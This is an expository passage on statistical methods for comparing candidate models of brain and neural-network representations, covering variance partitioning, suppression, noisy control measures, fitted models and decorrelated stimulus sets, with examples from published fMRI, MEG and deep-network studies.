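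Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, used fMRI to compare models based on spatial frequency, distance and object categories. They used encoding models, which predict each voxel's response directly from stimulus features, without a dissimilarity matrix, but they partitioned the variance with the same subtractions. In the early visual area V1, only the spatial-frequency model explained any unique variance. In areas that respond strongly to scenes, the models shared the variance they explained, so partitioning it could not show which of the three features those areas respond to.

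Some researchers divide the shared variance using Shapley values, which come from game theory and give each model its average gain in explained variance over all possible orders of entry. In the running example, S gets the average of 0.160 and 0.016, or 0.088, and V gets the average of 0.250 and 0.106, or 0.178, which add up to the full 0.266. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), which uses features from language models to predict brain responses to stories, reports Shapley values alongside unique variances because about 22% of the variance was shared. With two models, though, the method just splits the shared variance in half. If a network responded only to appearance, the semantic model would still get half of the 0.09, so a Shapley value above zero is no evidence that a network encodes the property.

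Shared variance helps answer a different question, whether one model can stand in for another. In *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, Bonner and Epstein (2018) had people draw the routes they would take through 50 photographs of rooms, and built a dissimilarity matrix from the routes. This matrix correlated with fMRI responses in the occipital place area. They tested whether a network trained only to name types of scene could account for that correlation. Over half of the variance that the route matrix explained was shared with the network's fifth layer. This supports their claim that a single forward pass through a network can compute much of the relevant information. The shared variance cannot settle whether the brain area encodes routes or some visual feature that goes with them.

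### Shares of the total and shares of the explained

Researchers report these parts as shares of either the total variance or the explained variance, and the choice can change how large an effect seems. The unique variance of S is 1.6% of the total variance and 5.9% of the explained variance. The gap widens as the joint R² falls. In *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability*, an intelligence test uniquely accounts for 23.32% of the explained variance in how well people recognise emotions. The regression explains only 17% of the total variance, so the test uniquely accounts for 4% of the total.

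Bonner and Epstein's "over half" is a share of the variance that one model explains. The noise ceiling in the occipital place area was a correlation of 0.30, or about 9% of the variance. The model could therefore explain at most about 9% of the measured variation, and the network's layer accounted for over half of what the model explained. A small total is unavoidable with noisy data, and the result still matters, but "over half" alone doesn't show the scale.

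Dividing by the noise ceiling is another common adjustment. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports every R² for fMRI data as a share of the noise ceiling and includes only voxels with a ceiling above 5%. In a voxel with a ceiling of 0.10, a unique variance of 0.01 becomes 0.10, so readers need the ceiling as well as the corrected figure.

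Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025) report both unique and shared variance in *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*. They trained networks to predict what a viewer's eyes will land on next in a photograph, and compared them with fMRI responses of eight people to 515 scenes. Their best network explained more variance in the ventral visual cortex, a region involved in recognising objects and scenes, than any of the many other networks they tested. Among those other networks, the image classifier EfficientNet had the largest unique variance beyond their network, at 0.019. Their network accounted for 90% of the variance that EfficientNet explained, so EfficientNet must have explained about 0.19 in total.

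### Suppression

The shared variance in the four-object example was negative for two pairs of models, which would be impossible if it measured an overlap. The cause is suppression, in which two predictors together explain more than the sum of what each explains alone.

*Variance explained by different model components does not behave like a Venn diagram* (Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen, 2025) gives a minimal example in which the shared variance is negative. The data Y are the vector (1, 0), and the predictors are X1 = (1/√2, 1/√2) and X2 = (0, 1). The variance a predictor explains is the squared length of Y's projection onto it. X1 is at 45 degrees to Y and explains 0.5, and X2 is at a right angle to Y and explains 0. Together they explain all the variance, which is 1, because Y = √2 X1 − X2. The shared variance is the sum of the variances they explain separately minus the variance they explain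 together, so it is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5.

Suppose Y is the geometry of a network that ignores brightness. X1 is a semantic model derived from people's ratings of photographs, which were partly influenced by brightness, and X2 is a model of brightness alone. Subtracting brightness from the ratings removes its influence, so the two models together fit Y perfectly. The semantic model alone explains 0.5 of the variance, so the partition gives the brightness model a unique variance of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, although the network does not respond to brightness. Taking unique variance as evidence of what the network encodes would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion. The partial correlation of brightness with the network, given the semantic model, is −1, and the minus sign is at least a warning.

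A milder version of this occurs in the four-object example. Adding outline to category does not raise the explained variance, but adding outline to category and texture raises it by 0.057. Among the four pairs that mix an animal with a tool, those with higher outline ratings tend to have lower texture ratings, and the regression uses one to correct the other.

Negative parts also appear in published tables. *Emotion and expertise*, a study of how listeners judge emotion in music, reports a joint R² of 0.8334 for three musical cues. The part shared by attack rate (note onsets per second) and pitch height is −0.0179, or −2.15% of the explained variance. Because of negative parts like this one, the positive parts add up to about 105%.

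Thorat and colleagues warn that suppression probably inflates their estimates of unique variance. They add that this does not change their conclusion, because the rivals' unique variances are already tiny and a correction could only shrink them. The risk may be even lower than they suggest, because their regression did not allow negative weights. If two models correlate positively, suppression requires a negative weight, so it could arise in their analysis only where two networks' matrices correlated negatively.

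Not allowing negative weights also makes sense for squared distances. These are sums over units, so a negative weight does not correspond to anything the network could contain. But a regression with this constraint can explain less when a candidate model is contaminated. In the map arrows example, it would explain only 0.5 of the variance, because it could not subtract the brightness from the ratings.

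### Why explained variance does not behave like overlapping circles

Researchers often draw a partition as a Venn diagram, with one circle for each model and the shared variance where the circles overlap. Xiang and colleagues trace the idea to the analysis of variance, which the statistician Ronald Fisher developed for uncorrelated predictors, whose explained variances add up. They argue that the diagram misleads when predictors are correlated, and cite studies by Lescroart and colleagues and by Bonner and Epstein among those that extended it to such cases.

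One reason is suppression, which can make the shared variance negative, and an overlap cannot have a negative area. Xiang and colleagues find that suppression occurs for half of the possible combinations of correlations among two predictors and the data. Another reason is that the shared variance does not reliably grow as two models become more alike. In the table, the correlations of S and V with the network stay at 0.40 and 0.50, and only the correlation between the two models changes.

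| r(SV) | Joint R² | Unique to S | Unique to V | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.266 | 0.016 | 0.106 | 0.144 |
| 0.80 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| 0.95 | 0.308 | 0.058 | 0.148 | 0.102 |
| 0.98 | 0.455 | 0.205 | 0.295 | −0.045 |

The variances change as the circles suggest until the correlation between V and S reaches 0.80. At that point, the semantic model's correlation with the network is exactly what V alone would predict (0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40), so S adds nothing. Above 0.80, the regression gives S a negative weight and uses the small differences between two nearly identical matrices to improve the fit, so the unique variances rise and the shared variance falls.

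Xiang and colleagues give the condition under which shared variance is exactly zero, r(SV) = 2 × r(NS) × r(NV)/(r(NS)² + r(NV)²). Here that is 0.40/0.41, or about 0.976, so two nearly identical model matrices would appear as circles that do not overlap. In one of their worked examples, two predictors that correlate at 0.82 explain about 0.39 and 0.11 of the variance alone and 0.50 together. Predictors can therefore be correlated even when their separate explained variances add up to the joint one. Correlations this high are realistic, since category correlated at 0.94 with both outline and texture in the four-object example. If negative weights were not allowed, the last two rows of the table would show the same parts as the row for 0.80.

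Cross-validation fits the weights on some of the data and measures the explained variance on the rest. This guards against overfitting, the tendency of a regression with many weights to fit noise. When the same data are used for fitting and scoring, an extra predictor can never lower R², so even a random matrix gets a small positive unique variance. On held-out data, an extra predictor can make the predictions worse. If V alone explains 0.25 of the held-out variance and S and V together explain 0.24, the unique variance of S is −0.01. A negative unique variance is a sign of overfitting, while a negative shared variance usually means suppression, although noise in the estimates can also produce one. In *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex*, Gong, Huth and colleagues (2023) divided brain responses to stories among single speech sounds, pairs and triples. They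 corrected the seven resulting parts for bias in R², which they say could otherwise lead to nonsensical results.

Xiang and colleagues recommend drawing the data and the predictors as arrows, as in the map example, with the explained variance as the squared length of a shadow. The drawing shows that a predictor's contribution depends on the others. They do not object to the subtraction itself, since unique variance still correctly measures how much the fit worsens without a model, but it is not a fixed property of that model.

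### The residual method

The residual method is an alternative to variance partitioning. Researchers use the control features to predict the features of interest, then test how well the residuals predict brain activity. With one predictor, one control and ordinary regression, the two methods give the same answer. For example, the residuals from regressing S on V correlate with N at 0.125, and 0.125² is 0.016, the unique variance of S.

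Some researchers remove the control from the brain responses as well, as one analysis in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* does. That gives a squared partial correlation, so one has to multiply it by the proportion of variance the control leaves unexplained before subtracting it from the joint R².

Variance partitioning and the residual method give different results when there are thousands of features. Researchers then usually use ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero to limit overfitting. In *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings*, Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues (2025) point out that this shrinkage can leave some of the control's influence in the residuals. They compared variance partitioning with two versions of the residual method, one that removes the control with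 ridge regression and one that uses ordinary regression.

Schultheiß and colleagues began with simulated brain responses in which they had set the amounts of unique and shared variance. Variance partitioning slightly overestimated the true unique variance. The residual methods tended to underestimate it, and the ridge version had the larger errors. The researchers conclude that all the methods work but that variance partitioning is more robust.

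They then used fMRI recordings of people reading stories. A set of 985 features describing word meaning predicted activity in areas associated with meaning, but also in visual cortex. The visual cortex result was probably spurious, because words that differ in meaning also look different. Controlling for letter counts (26 features) removed most of this effect with every method. With motion energy as the control (4,028 features describing the movement of the letters), variance partitioning left the least variance to meaning in visual cortex and the ridge residual method left the most. The ridge result would have suggested that visual cortex encodes meaning regardless of what the letters look like.

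The true unique variance in the reading experiment is unknown. Schultheiß and colleagues treat a lower value in visual cortex as better because they expect no semantic information there. If visual cortex did carry some, the method that found the least would be the worst. The simulations avoid this problem, but they covered only two linearly related sets of features. Researchers normally use these methods with more sets, and Schultheiß and colleagues say those comparisons still have to be done. They also advise anyone who uses the residual method to check how well the control features predict the features of interest, which variance partitioning does not require.

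### Network layers against human labels

Deep networks trained to recognise objects predict activity in human visual cortex well, but not perfectly. In *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components*, Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) used variance partitioning to test whether properties that people can name, such as "furry", "eye" or "dog", explain some of the variance that the networks miss.

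Fifteen volunteers looked at 92 colour images of faces, bodies, natural objects and manufactured objects, each for half a second. Their responses were recorded millisecond by millisecond with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Jozwik and colleagues estimated the activity in three stages of the visual system: early areas (V1 to V3), intermediate areas (V4t and the lateral occipital areas) and late areas (inferior temporal and parahippocampal cortex). For each person and stage, they computed a dissimilarity matrix every two milliseconds.

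The network model came from CORnet-Z, which processes an image in a single forward pass, and CORnet-R, which also has feedback loops within each layer. Their layers and time steps gave 26 matrices. For the label model, 15 other people listed features and categories for the images, and another 14 judged which descriptions applied to which image. After merging near-duplicates, Jozwik and colleagues had 119 feature labels and 110 category labels. Each label gave a matrix with a 1 for every pair of images where the label applied to only one of them.

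A model with 229 matrices can overfit more easily than one with 26, so Jozwik and colleagues fitted the models before comparing them. They found the best weights for each model using the pairs among 84 of the images, then predicted the distances among the remaining eight, and repeated this with other divisions until they had predictions for all 4,186 pairs. Because they held out whole images, no test pair contained an image that had influenced the weights. Each model then had a single matrix of predictions. They regressed the measured distances on both matrices together and calculated the unique variance of each as the joint R² minus the R² of the other alone. They did not allow negative weights in either step.

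The table shows when each model's unique variance was significantly above its level before the image appeared. Times are in milliseconds after the image appeared, and some ranges include short gaps.

| Stage | Unique to networks | Unique to labels | Which was larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60–638, 818–884 | 124–654 | Networks, at 66–128, 422–544 and 820–844 |
| Intermediate | mostly 62–610 | mostly 118–546 | No significant difference |
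| Late | none | 104–640 | Labels, at 146–488 |

The networks explained variance in the late areas between 182 and 270 milliseconds when they were the only predictor. A simple correlation would have counted this as a match. The partition showed that the networks had no significant unique variance there, so the labels accounted for what the networks explained.

Jozwik and colleagues then split the labels into seven groups: colour, texture, shape, object parts, specific categories ("great dane"), basic categories ("dog") and general categories ("organism"). When each group was tested separately, only object parts, specific categories and basic categories explained variance in the late areas. In a regression that included those three groups and the networks, only object parts and basic categories explained unique variance.

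The result shows that these networks miss something systematic about the late visual areas. Jozwik and colleagues suggest that the cause is training. Both networks learned to sort images into 1,000 classes that include obscure dog breeds but not "face" or "animal", and a network trained on more human-like images and tasks might capture what they miss. The feedback loops in CORnet-R were not enough to do so. The finding also depends on which networks were in the regression, since a better network would leave less variance for the labels to explain. The significance tests, like those of Wu and Li, accounted only for variation between participants.

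## Candidate models as imperfect stand-ins

Researchers can control for visual similarity only through a particular measurement of it, such as search times from a group of volunteers, pixel differences, or distances in one layer of AlexNet. Partial correlation and variance partitioning remove only what that measurement captures. If the measurement is noisy, weights its features wrongly, or measures something other than its name suggests, effects of visual similarity that it misses can be wrongly attributed to a correlated rival model.

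### Noise in the control

Ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools both rise on hot days. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which temperature was the only link between the two. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, the partial correlation was 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance came from the temperature and the rest from error, which is fairly typical of a single questionnaire item in psychology. Ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths over and above heat in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

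Noisy dissimilarity matrices cause the same problem. Suppose that only appearance drives a network's geometry. The network's matrix N correlates at 0.50 with the true visual dissimilarities V, and a semantic model S correlates with V at 0.60. N and S then correlate at 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, and the partial correlation of S given V is 0. Now suppose that the researcher has only a noisy version of V with a reliability of 0.70, perhaps because few people rated the images. The error adds variance to V that neither N nor S shares, so it lowers both of V's correlations by a factor of √0.70, to 0.418 and 0.502. The formula for the partial correlation now gives

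(0.30 − 0.418 × 0.502) / √((1 − 0.418²)(1 − 0.502²)) = 0.09/0.786 ≈ 0.11.

For the 435 pairs from 30 stimuli, the usual formula gives this a p-value of about 0.02. The researcher would conclude that the network encodes meaning, although it responds only to appearance. The false partial correlation grows as the control becomes less reliable:

| Reliability of V | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
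|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation of S | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Variance partitioning has the same flaw. With a perfect measurement, V's unique variance is 0.16 and S's is 0. With a reliability of 0.70, they become 0.096 and 0.011.

Random error in the other two matrices is less harmful. Error in N lowers its correlations with S and V by the same factor, so a partial correlation of 0 stays at 0, and the same holds for error in S. Such error hides real effects but does not create false ones. Brain recordings are an exception, because noise also biases the distances themselves, as *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) points out. Suppose that two stimuli evoke the same true response in a voxel, but noise makes the recorded responses differ by 2 in one scanning run and by −1 in another. The squared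 differences are 4 and 1, so the stimuli seem distinct in both runs. If some stimuli have noisier recordings than others, they will seem more distinct than they are, and any candidate model that sets them apart will seem to fit better than it does. A cross-validated distance removes this bias by multiplying the differences from separate runs. Here that gives −2, and over many voxels such products average out to 0 because the noise in different runs is independent. However, the resulting estimate is more variable.

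Collecting more data makes a noisy control more misleading. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test at the 5% level would find a contribution from a predictor that has none. In the table, the predictor and the control are equally reliable, and the second column gives both the correlation between the predictor and the control and the correlation between the control and the outcome.

| Sample size | Correlation | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
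|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

Adding stimuli makes the estimate more precise but does not remove its bias. In the example with S and V, the estimate settles at 0.11 instead of 0. By the usual formula, a partial correlation of 0.11 has a p-value of 0.46 with 10 stimuli (45 pairs) and about one in a million with 60 stimuli (1,770 pairs). Shuffling the labels or resampling the stimuli corrects the uncertainty around the estimate but leaves the estimate at 0.11. A researcher who adds stimuli therefore also needs a more reliable control.

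Noise can also make one property look like two. Suppose two groups of volunteers rate the same visual property, each with a reliability of 0.80, and the property correlates at 0.50 with the outcome. Each set of ratings has a partial correlation of 0.17 with the outcome, given the other set. Westfall and Yarkoni found that with 300 observations, both partial correlations would be significant in over 65% of studies. If a researcher labelled one set "shape" and the other "category", the result would look like evidence that the network encodes both.

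The remedy is to include the error in the analysis. Structural equation modelling treats the control as an unobserved variable measured imperfectly in several ways, and estimates the error from how much those measurements disagree. Westfall and Yarkoni tested this on 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires. Three traits, including extraversion, are supposed to be the same in both. Ordinary regression nevertheless found many behaviours that each version of a trait predicted independently of the other, while structural equation modelling found almost none.

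Correcting for measurement error in the control requires much more data. When the control strongly affects the outcome and correlates strongly with the predictor, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.2 four times out of five takes about 200 observations if the control is measured perfectly, 400 if its reliability is 0.8 and 2,300 if its reliability is 0.4.

A correction also requires an estimate of the reliability. In the example, dividing V's observed correlations by √0.70 restores the true values of 0.50 and 0.60, and the partial correlation of S returns to 0. If the researcher wrongly assumed a reliability of 0.90, the partial correlation would be 0.09, and assuming 0.50 would give −0.21. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) notes that researchers avoid such corrections because they often lack the error variance. For a matrix based on ratings,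 they can estimate its reliability by splitting the raters into two groups and comparing the two groups' matrices. Tripling the number of raters would raise a reliability of 0.70 to 0.875 and lower the false partial correlation from 0.11 to 0.05.

If there is only one measurement, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities and checking where the conclusion changes. For illegal drug use, both questionnaires' versions of agreeableness made a significant contribution only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92. The reliabilities estimated from the individual questions were 0.73 and 0.79, so the two contributions were probably spurious.

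Reliability estimates detect only random error. Pixel differences are the same every time they are computed, so their reliability is 1, but they may be a poor measure of the visual similarity that matters to the network. If they correlate with it at 0.84, and the rest of what they measure is unrelated to N and S, the false partial correlation is again 0.11.

### What "semantic" and "perceptual" matrices contain

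Researchers usually name a matrix after its source. *Neural computations in prosopagnosia*, a study of a patient who has difficulty recognising faces, compares brain responses with "visual" and "caption" networks. One of the visual networks is AlexNet, trained on photographs of objects and faces. Its early layers respond to edges and orientations, and its late layers to whole objects. Training a network to sort images into classes pushes images of the same class together in the late layers, so a "visual" matrix from a late layer also contains a lot of category information.

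Controlling for such a matrix can remove the effect the researcher is looking for. Suppose a brain area responds only to category, and the category matrix correlates at 0.50 with the area's geometry. A late-layer matrix that correlates at 0.90 with the category matrix would then correlate at 0.45 with the brain area, only because of category. The category matrix explains 25% of the variance alone, but less than 5% beyond what the late-layer matrix explains. The late-layer matrix explains 20% alone, and a reader who trusted its label would credit that 20% to appearance.

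Word embeddings have the reverse problem. Texts describe how things look, so an embedding trained on them can place lemons near canaries partly because both words appear near "yellow". If a network responds to colour and the visual control measures only outline, the embedding may explain unique variance unrelated to meaning. The embedding also reflects function and habitat, so its overall correlation with the network does not show whether colour, function or habitat is responsible.

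Labels that people supply also mix visual and semantic information. In *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur, 2016), volunteers described 96 images by category and by visible features. The feature list included "eye", "head" and "skin", which apply mostly to animals, and "building" and "shoes", which are themselves objects. Some volunteers asked to judge features ticked "hammer" for a hammer, and the researchers removed such answers. In their later comparison with deep networks, Jozwik and colleagues called the combined labels "visuo-semantic", a more accurate name.

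*A gradual transition toward categorical representations along the visual hierarchy*, a study of how the brain represents stimulus orientation, warns against using a matrix derived from behaviour as the only model of a brain area. Behaviour is the output of the whole brain, and the geometry can differ between areas and tasks. A matrix of search times, for example, may partly reflect people recognising what they are looking at.

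A more careful description of a candidate matrix would name the layer, the training task or the question that the volunteers answered. Researchers can also compare the matrix with simpler ones. If a "visual" matrix correlates more strongly with category than with outline, colour or texture, controlling for it is close to controlling for category.

### Fixed and fitted models

A candidate model can contain the right features and still predict the wrong distances. In the example with the cat and the tools, one unit's activation differed by 4 between animals and tools, and the other's differed by 3 between the cat and hammer and the dog and wrench. Suppose a brain area makes the same two distinctions, but with differences of 2 and 6. The squared distances in the network and the brain area correlate at only 0.17. Multiplying the first unit's squared differences by 0.25 and the second's by 4 makes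 the two sets of distances match exactly.

A fixed model uses the features as they are, while a fitted model estimates weights for them from part of the data and tests those weights on the rest. The simplest kind of fitted model has one weight per feature, which stretches or shrinks the geometry along that feature. A more flexible kind has a separate weight for every feature in every voxel, so it can also mix features. For the 114 category labels and 316 voxels that Jozwik and colleagues used in 2016, the more flexible kind would need 36,024 weights. With only 96 images, it would fit the training data perfectly without necessarily predicting new data.

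Khaligh-Razavi, Henriksson and colleagues (2017), in *Fixed versus mixed RSA*, compared fixed features with flexibly fitted ones for fMRI responses to natural images. A model based on edges at different orientations and scales was among the best for early visual areas and performed about equally well with and without fitting. The higher layers of a deep network best explained the later lateral occipital region, but only after fitting. Khaligh-Razavi and colleagues suspect that the network needed fitting because it was trained to distinguish 1,000 categories whose training frequencies did not match how often people encounter them or how much they matter in everyday life, so some features may have been too prominent and others not prominent enough.

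Fitting can also change how competing models rank. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, fitting improved the match between deep networks and human inferior temporal cortex (IT) by 124%. After training and fitting, all the network architectures performed equally well.

In 2016, Jozwik and colleagues compared fixed and fitted versions of category and feature models. They turned 114 category labels and 120 feature labels into matrices, as in their later comparison with deep networks. The fixed models weighted every label equally, while the fitted models gave each label its own non-negative weight and were again tested on held-out images. They tested the models on fMRI responses from four people and on similarity judgments from 16 others, who arranged the images on a screen so that similar ones were close together.

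In IT, the fitted category and feature models performed about equally well, combining them did not significantly improve the result, and no model reached the noise ceiling. For the similarity judgments, the category model was far better than the feature model and came close to the ceiling, and adding features did not help. Fitting the weights improved every model's match to the similarity judgments. It also mattered in IT, where the feature model with equal weights was significantly worse than the fitted category model. Fitting only the category model would therefore have made categories seem to explain IT better than features do.

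Jozwik and colleagues interpret the tie in IT as evidence that the area represents visual features that help distinguish categories. We can't tell from the shared variance whether the area encodes those features or the categories themselves. The difference between IT and the judgments is stronger evidence, since both results come from the same 96 images and labels. But participants had time to name the images as they arranged them on a screen, so their judgments may reflect verbal categories as much as how similar the objects look.

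A fixed model may also fail because of how researchers measure the brain. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* (2016) simulated fMRI data from the layers of AlexNet, with each voxel averaging the activity of nearby units. Averaging distorted the geometry so much that four of the layers fell short of the noise ceiling even on data they had generated. An analysis that ignored the averaging could fail to identify the correct layer.

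Flexible fitting makes it harder to tell the candidates apart. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured this with 20 vision networks and millions of human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. They first fitted each network to the human judgments with a full matrix of weights, which can mix all the features. They then used each fitted network to generate artificial judgments, with enough randomness to make them as inconsistent as real people's. Finally, they fitted all 20 networks from scratch to each set of artificial judgments and checked whether the network that had generated the set best predicted new judgments from it.

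This worked less than 80% of the time, even with millions of artificial judgments. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time, so the test was informative, but its errors systematically favoured some networks over others. Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to changes in geometry caused by the fitting itself and to the number of dimensions the fitted networks effectively used. Testing predictions on held-out data prevents overfitting but does not solve this problem, because a wrong network with flexible weights can still make good predictions about new images.

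A fixed model tests whether the brain area or network gives the features the same prominence as the candidate does, whereas a fitted model tests whether the features can reproduce the geometry with any allowed weights. Fitting can therefore give a large weight to a feature that barely affects the candidate's own distances. For example, if a layer contains only weak category information, fitting can make it resemble a brain area dominated by category.

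### Which method picks the true model

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, simulated responses from known models and tested which methods picked the right one. They tested regression, which fits weights to predict the responses directly from the features, and RSA, which in their basic version compares fixed distance matrices. For simulated brain data, they also tested pattern component modelling (PCM). PCM uses a candidate's features to predict which stimuli should evoke similar responses across voxels, then calculates how probable the data would be if that prediction were correct, without fitting a weight for each feature in each voxel.

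In the first simulations, each stimulus had 20 features and one response, such as a reaction time. The true model contained all 20 features. Its rival was the same except that random values replaced some of them, while preserving the correlations among features. Gao and colleagues generated the responses either as a weighted sum of the features or from each stimulus's position along the main dimension of the stimuli's distance matrix. They used that position directly or after a transformation that flattened the extremes. The table shows how often each method chose the true model in 1,000 simulations with 200 stimuli and five replaced features. Both versions of RSA use correlation distances.

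| Source of the responses | Regression | RSA, ordinary correlation | RSA, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Geometry, direct | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Geometry, flattened | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Regression significantly outperformed RSA with rank correlation for the weighted sum, and both versions of RSA significantly outperformed regression for the flattened responses. The other differences from regression were not significant, but many of these scores were close to 100%, leaving little room for a difference. With 100 stimuli and direct responses from the geometry, RSA with ordinary correlation chose correctly in 95.6% of simulations and regression in 87.3%. The distance measure mattered at least as much as the method. For the flattened responses, RSA with Euclidean distances and ordinary correlation scored only 83.4%.

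Features that had no effect on the responses also affected RSA's accuracy. When Gao and colleagues raised the correlations among ten irrelevant features from 0.2 to 0.8, the accuracy of RSA with ordinary correlation fell from 91.6% to 76.1%, while regression stayed at about 94%. Regression can give irrelevant features weights near zero, but a fixed distance matrix includes them all, and ten correlated features act together like one large one. But adding 40 independent irrelevant features raised RSA's accuracy to 98.5% and lowered regression's to 90.0%.

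The brain simulations used 121 voxels and three scanning runs, and the rival differed from the true model in only one feature. In the table, noise is either independent in each voxel or, as is usual in fMRI, correlated between neighbouring voxels. RSA again uses correlation distances and ordinary correlation.

| Stimuli | Voxel noise | Regression | RSA | PCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Independent | 92.3% | 91.4% | 94.7% |
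| 200 | Correlated | 86.5% | 88.2% | 98.4% |
| 100 | Correlated | 69.4% | 72.7% | 88.7% |

PCM had an advantage with correlated noise, but Gao and colleagues had also given it an estimate of the noise correlations from 600 separate noise-only observations, which regression and this version of RSA did not use. They gave the same estimate to another version of RSA, which used cross-validated distances to remove bias. With 200 stimuli and correlated noise, that version scored 66.5% at choosing between models, compared with 59.8% for ordinary squared Euclidean distances and 88.2% for correlation distances.

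*Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) helps to explain PCM's results by showing that all three methods rely on the same statistical summary of the data. PCM gives the most powerful test if its assumptions hold, including that the responses follow a Gaussian distribution. Regression can come close if it shrinks its weights appropriately, and so can RSA if it accounts for the dependence between distances. Gao and colleagues used unshrunk regression and ordinary correlations in the simulations above, so their results may understate what these two methods can do.

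They also tested whether fitting helps to choose between models. With 200 stimuli and little noise, fitting a weight for every feature in every voxel raised the true model's correlation with held-out data from 0.367 to 0.616. But it also raised the rival's from 0.333 to 0.585, so the gap between them shrank slightly. With more noise, fitting lowered the proportion of correct choices from 75.0% to 72.2% when the noise was independent, and from 72.8% to 67.6% when it was correlated. Only the drop with correlated noise was statistically significant.

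These simulations were favourable in some respects, because the true model was always one of the two candidates and its features contained no measurement error. Accuracy also depended heavily on how much the candidates differed. With one response per stimulus, regression chose correctly in 69% to 76% of cases when the rival differed in one feature, and in over 99% when it differed in ten. Researchers cannot change the features of a hypothesis in this way, but they can choose stimuli for which two hypotheses predict different distances.

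## Stimulus sets built to separate the candidate models

The overlap between candidate models depends on the stimulus set, and partial correlation and variance partitioning have to work with whatever overlap that set produces. A researcher can usually compute the correlation between two candidate models before recording any responses, and replace stimuli until it is low.

In the running example, the semantic and visual models correlated at 0.60 and shared over half of the variance they explained. If they had been uncorrelated, they would have shared none.

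Low correlations between the models also make the estimated regression weights more precise. The sampling variance of a weight is proportional to 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two predictors. Category and outline correlated at 0.94 in the four-object example, which makes the variance 8.6 times as large as with uncorrelated models.

A decorrelated stimulus set also protects against a noisy control, whereas a later statistical adjustment can do so only with an estimate of the noise. The noisy visual control described earlier gave the semantic model a false partial correlation of 0.11 because meaning correlated with appearance at 0.60. If that correlation were 0.25, the false partial correlation would be 0.04, and at 0 it would disappear however noisy the control was. This protection covers only the properties the researcher has decorrelated, so a set that separates meaning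 from outline may still link meaning to texture.

### Crossing shape with category

The most direct design crosses the factors, so that every category appears in every shape. If a snake, a hedgehog, a rope and a ball of string replace the cat, dog, hammer and wrench, each category has one long member and one round one. But the category and shape matrices correlate at −0.5, because every pair that matches in category differs in shape. With *m* stimuli in each of the four combinations, the correlation is −1/(4*m* − 2), which is about −0.03 when *m* is 8. A crossed design therefore needs several stimuli per combination to make the matrices nearly uncorrelated.

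Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used two sets of greyscale photographs that cross category with shape. Set A has 32 images, half of them animals, and each category is split evenly between elongated and compact shapes. Set B has 54 images, one for each combination of six categories (such as animals, tools and minerals) and nine shapes. Volunteers arranged the images on a screen by meaning and by shape, and the distances between the images gave the two candidate models. These models correlated at 0.006 for Set B but at 0.48 for Set A, even though both sets crossed the two factors. Zeman and colleagues therefore used partial correlation for Set A.

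They also checked whether category could be predicted from coarse image features. They described each image by the orientation, scale and approximate location of its edges, and trained a simple classifier on these descriptions. To test for category in Set A, for example, they trained it on elongated objects and tested it on compact ones. The classifier identified shape correctly 87.5% of the time in Set A and 69% in Set B, but category only 37.5% and 10% of the time, where chance was 50% and 17%.

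Zeman and colleagues then compared the two models with every layer of four networks trained on ImageNet. In the first layer, the correlation with shape was already significant in most cases, while the correlation with category was not. The category correlation stayed near or below the significance threshold until the last few layers and peaked in the final layer in all four networks. The table gives the final-layer correlations, which are partial correlations for Set A.

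| Network | Set A, shape | Set A, category | Set B, shape | Set B, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, still followed shape more closely than category on both sets, and so did ResNet50 on Set A.

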